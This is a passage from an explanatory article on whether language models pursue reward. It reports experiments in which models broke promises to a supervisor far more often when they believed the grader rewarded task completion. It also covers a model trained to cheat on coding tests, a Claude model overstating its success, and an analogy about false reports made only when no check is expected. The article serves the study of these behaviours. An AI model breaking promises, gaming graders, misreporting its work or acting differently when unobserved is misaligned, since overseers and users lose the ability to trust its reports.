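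One copy of each model was trained to believe that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another was trained to believe the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task.

| Model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
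|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, where models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

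They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. Reversing the models' beliefs about the grader changed how often this version made one coding choice by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The training material for the new beliefs never mentioned the cheats, so the model seems to have learned something broader than a few specific cheats.

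This is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, at least for language models. Turner had noted that he hadn't yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Pretraining data includes text about graders and tests, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the model's existing reasoning about them.

But the experiment doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. A model might satisfy its grader because it values approval for its own sake or because approval helps it achieve something else, and the measure is designed to count both. Most of the tasks were short, the trend comes from a single training run, and changing the models' beliefs may have changed the models in other ways. Rogero refers to the model as o3, but the results don't show how the released version, which had safety training, would behave.

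### Habits and flexible pursuit

A 2026 forum post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, argues that much of the misbehaviour in everyday use comes from habits that earned rewards in training, not from the pursuit of reward. One of its examples is that Anthropic's Claude Opus tends to make its work look more successful than it is. When asked, the model readily agrees that users don't want this, but it keeps doing it. An agent trying to please the user, or even just to seem successful, would presumably change its approach.

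One of the researchers behind the o3 studies replied that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and cited the experiment on changed beliefs. The post's author already accepted this, and answered that the behaviour people see depends on context. They therefore disagree mostly about how often each kind of behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

The distinction matters because random tests are much better at detecting habits. Suppose that on 5% of its shifts, a warehouse robot habitually reports that it has delivered every parcel when it has not. A check of 3,000 random shifts will find about 150 false reports, and the rate should stay about the same in later shifts of the same kind. If the robot instead gives false reports only when it expects nobody to check, the sample may contain none, and the rate in use will depend on how often it expects a check. The late o3 model is an example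 of the second kind of behaviour. Testing only the copy that believed its grader rewards honesty would not have shown how often the other copy broke its promise.
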